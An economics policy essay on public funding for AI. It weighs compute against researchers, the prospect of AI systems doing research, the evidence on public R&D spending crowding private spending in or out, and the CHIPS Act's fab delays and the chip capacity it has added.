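Spending more on compute makes researchers more valuable, so high salaries do not necessarily show that labs need researchers more than chips. A researcher who makes $1 billion of computing 1 percent more efficient saves a lab $10 million. If the lab's compute budget doubles, the same improvement saves $20 million. A state that paid for more chips could therefore raise researchers' pay without meaning to.

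The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is a better guide. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and a lab then uses 2 percent more of it per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of either input fairly well by using more of the other, but when it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back research.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fall on either side of this line. They get 2.58 when they count raw compute and about zero when they count the near-frontier experiments a lab can run.

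An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, and labs use 100 times as much research compute per employee. Since 100 is ten squared, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, so compute seems to replace people easily.

Now suppose that frontier models also need 1,000 times as much compute to train. An experiment near that scale has become 100 times more expensive relative to staff, even though compute itself is cheaper. The lab's research compute per employee has grown only 100-fold, so each employee gets a tenth as many of these experiments. A 100-fold price rise has cut use only tenfold, which gives a σ of 0.5 for the same lab under a different definition of an experiment.

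Raw compute is a reasonable measure if tests on small models reliably predict what will happen at full scale, but the number of large experiments matters more if important problems appear only in large models.

Whitfill and Wu see strengths in both versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed enormously. Their staff figures include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and pay websites. They also treat all researchers as equally good, a serious simplification in a market where a few people earn a hundred times as much as others.

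Whether chips or people are the tighter limit probably varies between labs. A university group with many good students and few chips would gain more from compute, while a new state laboratory with a large cluster and no experienced staff would need people first. Brockman's comment that teams' productivity depends directly on their compute suggests that chips are the tighter limit at the established labs, at least for now.

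### AI systems as researchers

AI models may ease the shortage of people much sooner than new doctoral places would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are mainly software tasks, and the length that models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, in about ten months models would be able to handle tasks that take a person a working month.

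Labs disagree about how much this has helped so far. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Progress might have slowed without AI, so the lack of acceleration doesn't prove that AI contributed little. OpenAI is investing in the idea, and 新智元 says the company recruited Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its research on self-improving AI.

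The benefit depends on which parts of research AI can do. If AI instantly did the tasks that now take half of researchers' time, research would only double in speed. If it did the tasks that take nine tenths of their time, research could become ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI progress that gets more work from each chip and progress that lets models take over tasks that previously needed a person. The second kind does more to relieve a shortage of researchers.

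The tasks left to humans may also become more valuable. A lab that can run thousands of AI researchers still needs people to choose goals and decide which results to trust, at least until models can do this reliably. A state could therefore face less competition for ordinary programmers but even more for the few people who can direct large research projects.

AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that runs these systems from the compute for their experiments and for training new models. A shortage of any of these could slow research. If each system used the equivalent of ten H100s all year, at $2.40 an hour per chip, it would cost about $210,000, far less than an experienced human researcher at a frontier lab. But 100,000 of them would need a million H100s and about 1.7 gigawatts of power, not counting their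 experiments. That is nearly as much capacity as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

The estimates of σ matter most here. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers can't cause runaway progress unless ideas also become much easier to find. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible because better thinking can replace many experiments. AI researchers might also learn to predict large-scale results from smaller tests, and so need less compute. If they don't, labs would soon have far more ideas than they could test and would bid even harder for chips.

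## Statistical studies of public money and private investment

For decades, economists have measured how companies change their own research spending when the state adds money. Public money crowds out private money if companies then spend less of their own, and crowds it in if they spend more. Most of the evidence comes from small firms, drug companies and defence contractors, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

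### What a company would have spent anyway

Suppose a company gets a $2 million state grant and does $12 million of research that year, including the grant. Its accounts don't show how much research it would have done without the grant. If it would have done $10 million, the grant added $2 million of research and displaced no private spending. If it would have done $12 million anyway, the grant only saved the company money. If it would have done $9 million, the grant added $2 million and led the company to spend another $1 million of its own.

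Comparing companies that got grants with companies that didn't fails to isolate the effect of the grants, because agencies choose promising firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that American firms with more employees and more research won more grants. A simple comparison would therefore attribute to the grants research that these firms were already going to do. New scientific opportunities can also make public and private spending rise together without one causing the other. When gene splicing became possible, for example, governments and companies both had reasons to spend more on it.

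David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of research on that question. A third of the results they collected showed public money replacing private money on balance.

| Results that found displacement | US data | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single firms or parts of firms | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
| Whole industries or countries | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
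| All | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

David and colleagues warn against using these counts to settle the question, since the studies cover different programmes and vary in quality. They also give two reasons to distrust the low rate of displacement in the second row. Public and private money both flow to industries with good opportunities, and when public spending raises researchers' pay, companies can spend more on research without getting more of it.

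The estimates vary in size as much as in sign. Lichtenberg (1984) found that an extra federal dollar reduced an industry's own research spending by 8 cents, while Levin and Reiss (1984) found that it added between 7 and 74 cents. Mansfield and Switzer (1984) interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy projects. The executives reported that an extra public dollar brought in only 6 cents of company money over two years, but that losing a public dollar cut company spending by 44 cents over three years. A programme that Congress starts and then cancels could therefore leave companies spending less on research than before it began.

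### Why the choice of project matters

In the model David and colleagues use, a company ranks its possible projects by expected return and works down the list until the next one would not cover the cost of raising money. If five projects cost $1 million each and return 20, 15, 12, 9 and 6 percent a year, a small firm with $2 million and no willing lender does the first two. A $1 million grant lets it do the third.

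A rich company that can borrow at 10 percent does the first three without help. If the state pays for one of them, the company saves $1 million and still does the same three. Supporting the fourth project would work much better. If the state paid a little over a tenth of its cost, the company's return would rise above 10 percent, so about $100,000 of public money would bring in about $900,000 of private money. But officials would need to know which project was fourth, and the company has no reason to tell them.

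Officials may prefer to fund projects that don't need public money. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that agencies that fund the most commercially promising proposals can point to plenty of products, but that this creates "an illusion of success" because companies would have paid for many of those products themselves. David and colleagues also think that pressure for high success rates pushes agencies towards such projects.

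Public money can bring in private money in other ways. A grant may pay for a laboratory that the company also uses for its own projects, or a lender may take the grant as evidence that the company is sound. A government contract may be a sign that large orders will follow.

### American grants to small firms

The best-known evidence for displacement comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which American federal agencies fund research at small companies. Wallsten studied firms that won awards from eleven agencies between 1990 and 1992, firms that applied and lost, and eligible firms that never applied. To separate the effect of the grants from the quality of the firms, he used the size of the budget from which each firm could have won an award, because a firm in a well-funded field was more likely to win regardless of its quality.

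Wallsten found that each grant dollar replaced nearly a dollar of the firm's own research spending, and that awards had no clear effect on employment. This result is weaker than its fame suggests, because only publicly traded firms disclosed their research spending, which cut the sample from 481 firms to 81. Those 81 could raise money on the stock market, so they resemble the rich company in the example more than they resemble a typical small firm.

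In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the same programme and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally promising, so later differences between them probably come from the grant. The rankings cover 1995 to 2013, according to Howell's (2019) report for the department.

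Howell (2014) reported in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that an early-stage award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Patents and revenue also rose, and the effects were larger for firms short of cash.

The second, larger round of grants did much less. In the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell writes that it had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often others cited them. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners didn't apply for the second round, and Howell found signs that these were the stronger firms. An agency that gives more money at a later stage may therefore be choosing from weaker applicants.

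A grant might help a firm by supplying cash or by acting as a seal of approval for investors. Santoleri et al. could separate the two because some small and medium-sized firms in the grant scheme they studied received an official quality stamp but no money. Those firms did not improve. Howell also concluded that certification was probably not why the energy grants worked.

Howell's and Wallsten's results can both be true. Howell mainly studied young private firms and measured whether they attracted investors, while Wallsten measured how much listed firms spent on research. Venture capital funds also have limited money, so if a fund backs a grant winner instead of some other startup, the winner gains but total investment stays the same. Comparing grant winners with losers can't show whether this happened.

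### Health research and company patents

Public money can also help companies that receive none of it, by producing knowledge they can use. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) looks for this effect in 153,076 grants the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2005.

Azoulay and colleagues divided the grants by disease, scientific field and year, and used a quirk of the NIH's rules to find areas that got extra money by luck. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own field. Each institute, which usually covers one group of diseases, then compares these ranks across committees and funds the best until its budget runs out. Among the applications closest to the cut-off, each research area should win about half. If an area has ten of these and wins seven, the two extra grants are a windfall. They checked that windfalls in one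 year did not predict funding in the years before or after, as they probably would if the lucky areas were better.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, with a plausible range from about zero to a little over five. A simpler method that did not rely on windfalls gave a much more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but it does less to rule out the possibility that the NIH picked fields that were about to advance quickly anyway.

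Azoulay and colleagues allowed for crowding out by counting all company patents in related areas, including those that didn't cite NIH research. This total rose, which it should not have done if public projects had merely replaced private ones. But companies could have patented more while spending less if public research had made their own work more productive. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the grants increased private invention, but weaker evidence that they increased private spending.

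The effects took a long time to appear. Only about 20 percent of the grants from 1980 to 1985 led to research cited in a patent within ten years. The share for grants from the early 1990s was on course to reach almost 40 percent. Toole (1999), reviewed by David and colleagues, found that drug companies increased their own research six to eight years after the government funded more basic research. A 10 percent increase in the stock of public research was associated with about 5 percent more company research. A state that wants AGI within five years might get very little of this benefit in time.

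### Defence research across countries

The strongest evidence for large-scale crowding in comes from military budgets. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) covers 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009 and more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change defence budgets for reasons mostly unrelated to the prospects of any particular industry. But some industries depend on military research much more than others. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's public funding from its usual share of the national defence research budget. When that budget rose after the attacks of September 2001, for example, American aerospace gained far more than textiles.

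In the international data, 10 percent more public funding led to about 5 percent more private research in the same industry a year later, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 percent. For individual French firms, the increase was about 1.2 percent, and the plausible range just includes zero.

These percentages can mean very different sums of money. At the averages in the international data, a 5 percent increase comes to $6 of private research for each extra public dollar. But American aerospace companies got $4.3 billion from the government in 2002 and spent $5.3 billion of their own, so for them the same percentage comes to 64 cents per public dollar. The French firms added about 85 cents for each public euro.

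The formula gives absurd results when private spending is thousands of times larger than public spending. At the National AI Research Resource's ratio of $23,000 of private spending to $1 of public spending, each extra public dollar would bring in about $12,000 of private money. The percentages come from industries where the state paid for a substantial part of the research.

Companies might also spend more on research because they expect the military to buy more planes, whoever pays for the research. Moretti and colleagues tested this with military purchases and wages unrelated to research, and found that neither predicted private research spending. This weakens the objection, though they accept that expected orders may still play some part.

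Spending can rise without producing more research if the money goes to higher pay. Moretti and colleagues found, in the simpler versions of their analysis, that the number of research workers grew much more than their pay. They suggest that researchers may have moved in from other industries or countries, which is good for the industry that gains them but may add little to research worldwide.

Correcting the defence results for the way governments choose industries made the effect larger than in a simple comparison, perhaps because governments often support industries that are falling behind. So the usual worry, that states choose industries that would have succeeded anyway and then take credit for their success, can be wrong in a particular case.

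### Tax credits and the price of equipment

A state can also cut companies' taxes when they invest and let them choose the projects. This keeps officials from picking projects that companies would have paid for anyway, but the subsidy may then go to whoever sells the equipment. Goolsbee attributed a 3.5 to 7 percent rise in equipment prices, which lasted several years, to a 10 percent tax credit. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs and for equipment that faced little competition from imports. Workers who made the equipment also got higher wages.

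Later studies mostly found smaller price effects. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, found that tax incentives tended to change at the same time as equipment makers' costs, so Goolsbee may have blamed the tax credit for some price rises caused by more expensive materials. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data, but the effect shrank when they used revised figures and added later years. In some versions of their analysis, prices still rose by about as much as the subsidy, though modest changes in method made the increase disappear.

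They found a much clearer effect on quantities. A subsidy worth one percent of the price led companies to buy about 2 percent more equipment, while American factories produced only about 1 percent more. Imports supplied much of the rest. Their share of American equipment investment had grown from less than 5 percent in 1967 to more than half in 2015.

In *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?* (1998), Hassett and Hubbard concluded that most countries, probably including the United States, can buy more equipment on the world market without moving the price much. This is plausible for trucks or machine tools but much less so for AI chips, because the leading designers already use almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), leaving no large foreign supply to draw on.

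Prices also behave differently in the two markets. Across the types of equipment that House and colleagues studied, the quantity that companies bought typically fluctuated by about 11 percent and prices by 2 percent. In the memory market in 2026, however, SK Hynix's average price more than tripled in a year, while the industry's output grew by about a quarter. Goolsbee's finding about long order backlogs is therefore probably a better guide to AI chips than the later averages for all equipment, even if his overall estimate was too high.

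### Cash, timing and spare capacity

Access to money explains part of the disagreement between the studies. Howell found the largest benefits among firms that were short of cash, and Wallsten found displacement among firms that could sell shares. Company size is a less reliable guide. Blank and Stigler (1957) compared American firms with and without government contracts and found signs of displacement in the full sample, but of crowding in among firms with more than 5,000 employees. In the French data, smaller firms also seemed to add less of their own money than larger ones, but that estimate is imprecise. Large companies may be better at finding other uses for what they learn from a government project.

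The effect of public money also depends on the stage of research. Companies have less reason to pay for early work, because it may fail and competitors can use the results. When the work is close to market, companies can expect to keep more of the profit and will often go ahead without help. The weak results from Howell's second-round grants are consistent with this, although the lower quality of the applicants could also explain them.

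Neither cash nor timing helps much if suppliers are already producing all they can. In David and colleagues' model, public spending is more likely to attract private investment when the state uses a small share of the available researchers and equipment, and when the supply of researchers can grow easily. A small programme in a field with spare researchers may therefore attract private money, while a much larger version may push private projects out.

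Less private spending can also be a good result. Irwin and Klenow (1996) found that American chipmakers cut their own research spending after joining a government-supported consortium. The two economists thought the members no longer needed to duplicate each other's work. If so, the companies learned as much for less money, although anyone looking only at budgets would have counted the cut as displacement.

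### How the pattern might apply to AI

None of these studies covers frontier labs or hyperscalers, so what follows is inference. The inference is easier for Amazon and Microsoft, which can borrow cheaply, choose projects with large expected profits, and already plan to build as much as their suppliers allow. If a state paid for one of their planned data centres, the subsidy would probably displace nearly all of the private money, much as Wallsten found for listed firms. Subsidizing a project they had rejected would add more investment, but the state would still have to identify one.

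OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. They depend on outside investors, as Howell's energy startups did, and would probably spend any grant quickly. But the energy startups needed money to test technologies that few investors had noticed, while investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies. The energy startups could also buy what they needed without affecting its price.

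A lab could therefore increase its spending by the full amount of a grant without adding to the world's supply of compute. Suppose private companies spend $800 billion on chips and data centres, and continue to spend that much when a state adds $80 billion. A study of budgets would find no crowding out. But if supply hardly responds and prices rise by 9 percent, the private companies get about 8 percent less for their money. An evaluation of a public AI programme would need to measure compute as well as spending to detect this displacement.

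Public money is more likely to draw in private money when it funds research that companies neglect because they couldn't keep the benefits to themselves. This might include training methods that anyone may use, or memory designs that are ten years from production. Such work most resembles the NIH's basic research and the early energy grants. The programme could also be small enough to have little effect on prices. One billion dollars a year is about 0.1 percent of what the five largest corporate spenders planned for 2026. The main drawback is the delay, which was often ten years or more in medicine. It might be shorter in AI, because researchers can test and copy an idea much faster than drug companies can, but a new memory design would still need a fab.

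A state could get better evidence by designing its programme to be evaluated. David and colleagues argue that large improvements in knowledge will probably come only from combining better-designed policies with modern statistics. A public computing programme with more good applicants than chips could rank them, fund those above a cut-off, and record how much compute the rest bought. If applicants just below the cut-off bought nearly as much as those just above it received, most of the public money would have gone to research that was going to happen anyway. The comparison would still not reveal any rise in chip prices, because both groups would pay the higher price.

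## The CHIPS Act as a case history of subsidy and delay

Most of the grants in those studies paid for research. The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, put public money into chip factories. About three years later, AI companies ran short of 3 nm wafers and memory. The shortage would have been milder if the law had led to many new factories opening by then.

### What the law offered

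Congress set aside $39 billion for grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States, and another $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a plant and its equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Department of Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025. About 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic and 20 percent for leading-edge memory.

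The tax credit is usually worth more than the grant. On a $20 billion fab, the credit would come to $5 billion, while a grant at Samsung's rate of 12.8 percent would come to about $2.6 billion. The credit is also easier to plan around, because any company that meets the rules can claim it, while a company seeking a grant has to persuade officials and negotiate a contract.

### Two years to the first award

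According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Commerce Department first had to set up an office, consult industry and write a strategy. It invited applications in February 2023 and offered the first preliminary terms that December. Officials then checked each company's plans and negotiated a contract. They announced the first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the CHIPS Act passed.

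Even then, companies had to wait for the money, because Commerce generally pays only after a company reaches an agreed milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in grants by April 2026. Of the amount paid, Intel received $7.9 billion under special terms, and the other companies received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their awards.

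Construction may not have been as slow as the payments, since most milestones were not yet due. Excluding Intel, companies had completed 24 milestones, about half of them on or before the expected date. Another 125 were still in progress, nine of them behind schedule.

A company that expects a subsidy may put off building until it has a contract. Suppose a fab will earn $2 billion a year, and starting early would weaken the company's case for a $2.6 billion grant. Waiting a year costs at most $2 billion, so the company waits. The Congressional Research Service finds signs of this at Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, which makes older kinds of chips. All three were seeking government money at the time, so they had a reason to blame the government for their delays.

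The prospect of a subsidy can also make companies move sooner. The same report cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that chipmakers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Some of the law's effect therefore came before it was enacted in August 2022, and a simple comparison of plans before and after that date would miss it.

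### Planned and actual dates

Most of the dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest from the companies' announcements. The SK Hynix plant will package HBM, and Amkor's will package chips that other companies make.

| Project | Announced | Ground broken | Final award | Earlier date for first output | Actual or latest date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2020 | 2021 | November 2024 | 2024 | Late 2024 | Little or none |
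| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | 2022 | November 2024 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About a year |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2022 | December 2024 | 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | At least two years |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | September 2022 | November 2024 | 2026 | 2030 | Four years |
| Micron, New York | October 2022 | January 2026 | December 2024 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | About two years |
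| Micron, Idaho | September 2022 | September 2022 | December 2024 | – | 2027 | – |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | April 2024 | – | December 2024 | – | 2028 | – |
| Amkor, Arizona | November 2023 | October 2025 | December 2024 | 2027 | 2028 | About a year |

Intel's delay had more to do with customers than with public money. The company said its new schedule reflected business needs and market demand, and in July 2025 it repeated that it might cancel the Ohio fab if it couldn't find more customers. A grant makes a fab cheaper to build but doesn't bring in customers. A government promise to buy some of the output would have dealt with Intel's problem more directly.

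Delaying some projects can also be part of a faster plan. GAO describes a company that delayed two projects by two years so that it could add a third elsewhere and open it sooner. GAO doesn't name the company, but the description fits Micron, which delayed its New York project while adding a second fab in Idaho. If the company is Micron, the New York delay makes the memory programme look slower than it is.

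### What TSMC had already planned

In 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed, TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab. It started building in 2021, and the fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC's final award came in November 2024, too late for the grant money to speed up construction.

The tax credit could have helped earlier. According to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*, it applies to property that companies put into service after 2022, and TSMC was still installing tools in the first fab in 2023. TSMC may also have expected some federal help from the start. But it had committed to the project and begun construction before Congress agreed to pay, so it would probably have built the first fab without the law.

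The case for an effect is stronger for the fabs that followed. The table shows how TSMC's plans for Arizona grew.

| Date | Total plan | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion, one fab | The law was still two years away |
| December 2022 | $40 billion, two fabs | The law had passed four months earlier |
| 2024 | $65 billion, three fabs | TSMC negotiated and signed its award |
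| March 2025 | $165 billion, six fabs and two packaging plants | President Trump argued for chip tariffs instead of grants |
| July 2026 | $265 billion, ten fabs and two packaging plants | A US-Taiwan trade deal was in place, and AI orders were strong |

TSMC's second fab added $28 billion to the plan. If all of that had qualified for the 25 percent tax credit, the credit alone would have been worth $7 billion. That is enough to influence where a company builds, and TSMC announced the expansion soon after the law passed. But its American customers also wanted chips made in the United States, so the law was probably only part of the reason for the second and third fabs.

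Grants can't explain the last $200 billion, because TSMC's award did not grow with the plan. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to the trade deal, while C.C. Wei, quoted in the same release, attributes it to demand from American customers. The department and Wei each had an interest in their own explanation, but customers had booked the entire fourth fab before TSMC broke ground, which makes Wei's easier to believe.

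A fab whose output customers have already booked would probably get built somewhere without a subsidy, but not necessarily in Arizona. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion in Taiwan and $26 billion in Arizona. A 35 percent credit, the current rate, would cut the Arizona cost to about $17 billion, so TSMC would build there instead. The subsidy would move the fab to the United States without increasing the number of fabs in the world.

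Arizona does appear more expensive. In 张's transcript of the October 2026 earnings call, TSMC says its new overseas fabs will take nearly two percentage points off its gross margin this year, and three to four points over the next few years. Two points of the sales TSMC expects in the fourth quarter is about $1.1 billion. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant would cover a loss of that size every quarter for a year and a half.

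### One year lost and most of one regained

The second fab shows most clearly how money and customers each affected the schedule. TSMC planned to start production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). In January 2024, while waiting for its preliminary award, the company delayed the start by at least a year, citing uncertainty about CHIPS funding as one reason. It later moved the target to 2028.

Then AI demand rose. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC moved its target up to the second half of 2027 because its American customers pressed for an earlier date. By October it was aiming for the third quarter. The grant stayed the same size, so customer pressure seems to have saved several months and possibly more than a year.

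TSMC could move faster because it already had a building. It finished the structure in 2025 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), but Chen puts the arrival of the tools in the last quarter of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). If the subsidy helped TSMC build early, it gave the company a useful option when demand surged. For the same reason, a state might do well to pay for empty cleanrooms before it knows who will need them.

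### Building in Arizona and in Taiwan

TSMC's second Arizona fab will take nearly five years from the start of construction to volume production. In October 2026, TSMC said it had decided to build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and expected volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

Slow American construction explains only part of the gap. TSMC had probably prepared the Tainan site before announcing the fab, which can share staff and suppliers with the fabs next door. TSMC also chose to delay the Arizona fab when funding was uncertain. Even so, the gap is so large that a state interested only in speed would want the next fab in Taiwan, and the CHIPS Act couldn't pay for one there.

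Labour problems caused the clearest delay at the first Arizona fab. In July 2023 TSMC moved its target for starting production from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked people with the skills to install chipmaking equipment. It wanted to bring workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected. That December the two sides reached an agreement that reportedly combined a training programme with permission for some foreign specialists. TSMC started production in late 2024, so it recovered most of the lost time.

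The law put little money into this problem. Commerce awarded thirteen companies $293 million for training, about 1 percent of the grants. GAO reports that Commerce had paid out $11.2 million of it by April 2026. Visas for Taiwanese workers would have helped sooner than more training money. Extra training money in 2023 wouldn't have produced experienced installers in time for the first fab, though it could have helped with the later ones.

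The first fab seems to have worked well once it opened. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* reports that the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, is about the same as in Taiwan. The American disadvantage is therefore mainly in cost and building time, not chip quality.

### Wetlands and packaging

Federal money can trigger federal environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major actions before making a final decision, and funding a fab can count as a major action. Congress exempted some CHIPS projects from these reviews in 2024, two years after passing the subsidy.

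The exemption didn't help Micron in New York, where it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. Micron announced the project in October 2022 and didn't start work until January 2026. It reportedly pushed back its schedule after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage, though the county government blamed labour and supply shortages. Opponents went to court after work began. Some residents wanted Micron to replace the wetlands and protect workers and neighbours from toxic chemicals, and a faster review wouldn't have settled those concerns.

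Permits also mattered in Arizona. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* describes the start of construction on the third fab in April 2025. TSMC was presumably ready to build before the permit arrived, so at that point an earlier permit would have sped up construction more than a larger grant.

A 4 nm wafer from Phoenix can't become a leading AI chip without advanced packaging such as CoWoS, and TSMC has no plant in Arizona that does it. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that the company had started early construction on one by April 2026. Amkor's packaging plant is due in 2028. Its site was changed, which a local report attributed partly to residents' fears about polluted water.

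Until these plants open, chipmakers can fly the wafers to Asia for packaging, which should add days instead of months. The missing plants therefore did little to slow AI development. Their absence matters much more to a government that wants a supply of chips independent of Taiwan.

### Changes since 2025

Congress raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent in 2025, but a project qualifies only if construction begins by the end of 2026. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, wants the deadline extended by several years because fabs take so long to plan. Senior senators from both parties support an extension.

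The credit's deadline gives companies a strong reason to start construction early. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, 27 days before the credit was due to close to new projects, and gave no date for production. It may have needed the site then anyway, but a 35 percent credit on a $20 billion fab is worth $7 billion, so a company could sensibly begin work years before it can get the tools. A state that wanted chips sooner would do better to tie part of the credit to the date production starts.

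The Trump administration also renegotiated the grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June 2025 that grants of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, so no company had publicly lost any of its award by July 2026. The government was promised more investment for each grant dollar, but AI demand might have brought much of the increase without renegotiation.

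The government renegotiated Intel's award on more unusual terms in August 2025, agreeing to release $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion for a military chip programme, in return for 9.9 percent of the company. Commerce removed the milestones Intel had not reached, so the company no longer has to report progress on them. It counted all of Intel's projects as complete because the company had already spent enough to justify the full award, although the Ohio fab isn't due to open until 2030.

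There is a case for paying Intel this way, because the company needed cash and TSMC's customers would benefit from a second supplier if Intel survived. However, Intel now loses no grant money if it builds late, whereas the vaccine research recommends rewarding speed.

Newer awards have moved away from AI chips. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, Commerce funded nine projects in areas such as magnets, metal refining and power electronics. None of them will make leading-edge logic or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

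Commerce also cancelled awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, including one to a new national research centre. It objected on legal grounds to how the previous administration had set up the centre, and it wanted to change the programme's priorities. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost as a result. Public money is least likely to replace private money when it funds research, so the cancellations may harm long-run chip supply more than some of the fab delays. One of the new research awards does address a serious bottleneck. It gives the company xLight $150 million to develop a different light source for EUV tools, though ASML's customers are unlikely to benefit for years.

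### How much AI capacity the law has added

By the end of 2026 the law has probably added very little. The only large new fab on the list that makes advanced chips is TSMC's first one in Arizona, which the company had planned before the law. It makes 4 nm chips, while the newest AI chips need 3 nm.

Much of the Arizona fab's output also goes to Apple, which expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. If each wafer yields 500 to 1,000 chips, that takes 100,000 to 200,000 wafers. The fab could have used those wafers for AI chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm process, but many of those AI chips would also have needed HBM, which is scarce.

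Making chips in Arizona may indirectly increase TSMC's 3 nm output in Taiwan. TSMC's 4 nm process is a refined version of its 5 nm process, and the company is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips. Making phone chips in Arizona reduces the work left for the Taiwan lines, so TSMC can convert them sooner. Nobody has published an estimate of how many 3 nm wafers this has added.

The second fab should make a more visible difference. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's planned output, so suppose it reaches 20,000 wafers a month in 2029.

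1. That is 240,000 wafers a year, or about 13 percent of the world's 3 nm output at the rate Epoch AI estimated for late 2025.
2. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, it would be enough for about 4.4 gigawatts of AI capacity a year if AI companies got all of it.
3. Each wafer needs about 20 passes through an EUV tool, so the fab would need about eight tools.

Four gigawatts a year is more than twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But it is about 2 percent of the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel considers the upper limit for 2030, and only some of the four gigawatts would be due to the law.

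The world may gain less than the United States does. ASML has sold nearly all its EUV tools through 2027, so putting eight in Arizona probably leaves eight fewer for other fabs. But Chiam and colleagues expected cleanroom space, not tools, to limit TSMC until about 2028. If they are right, a finished building in Arizona lets TSMC use tools it would otherwise have no room for, and most of the fab's early output adds to world supply.

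The third fab, for 2 nm and newer chips, is due by the end of the decade. Chen reports that its tools should start arriving in September 2027, so it could add a similar amount by 2030. The fourth and fifth fabs have less time to add output by then, and Intel's Ohio fab would only just be opening.

The law has probably added no HBM so far. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package memory, but the DRAM in each stack has to come from a fab, and DRAM is the scarcer part. Micron's Idaho fab matters more because it would make DRAM. If it made 50,000 wafers a month, it could supply about 3.5 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, based on Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt. Its actual output could be quite different, and Micron would sell some of the memory to other customers.

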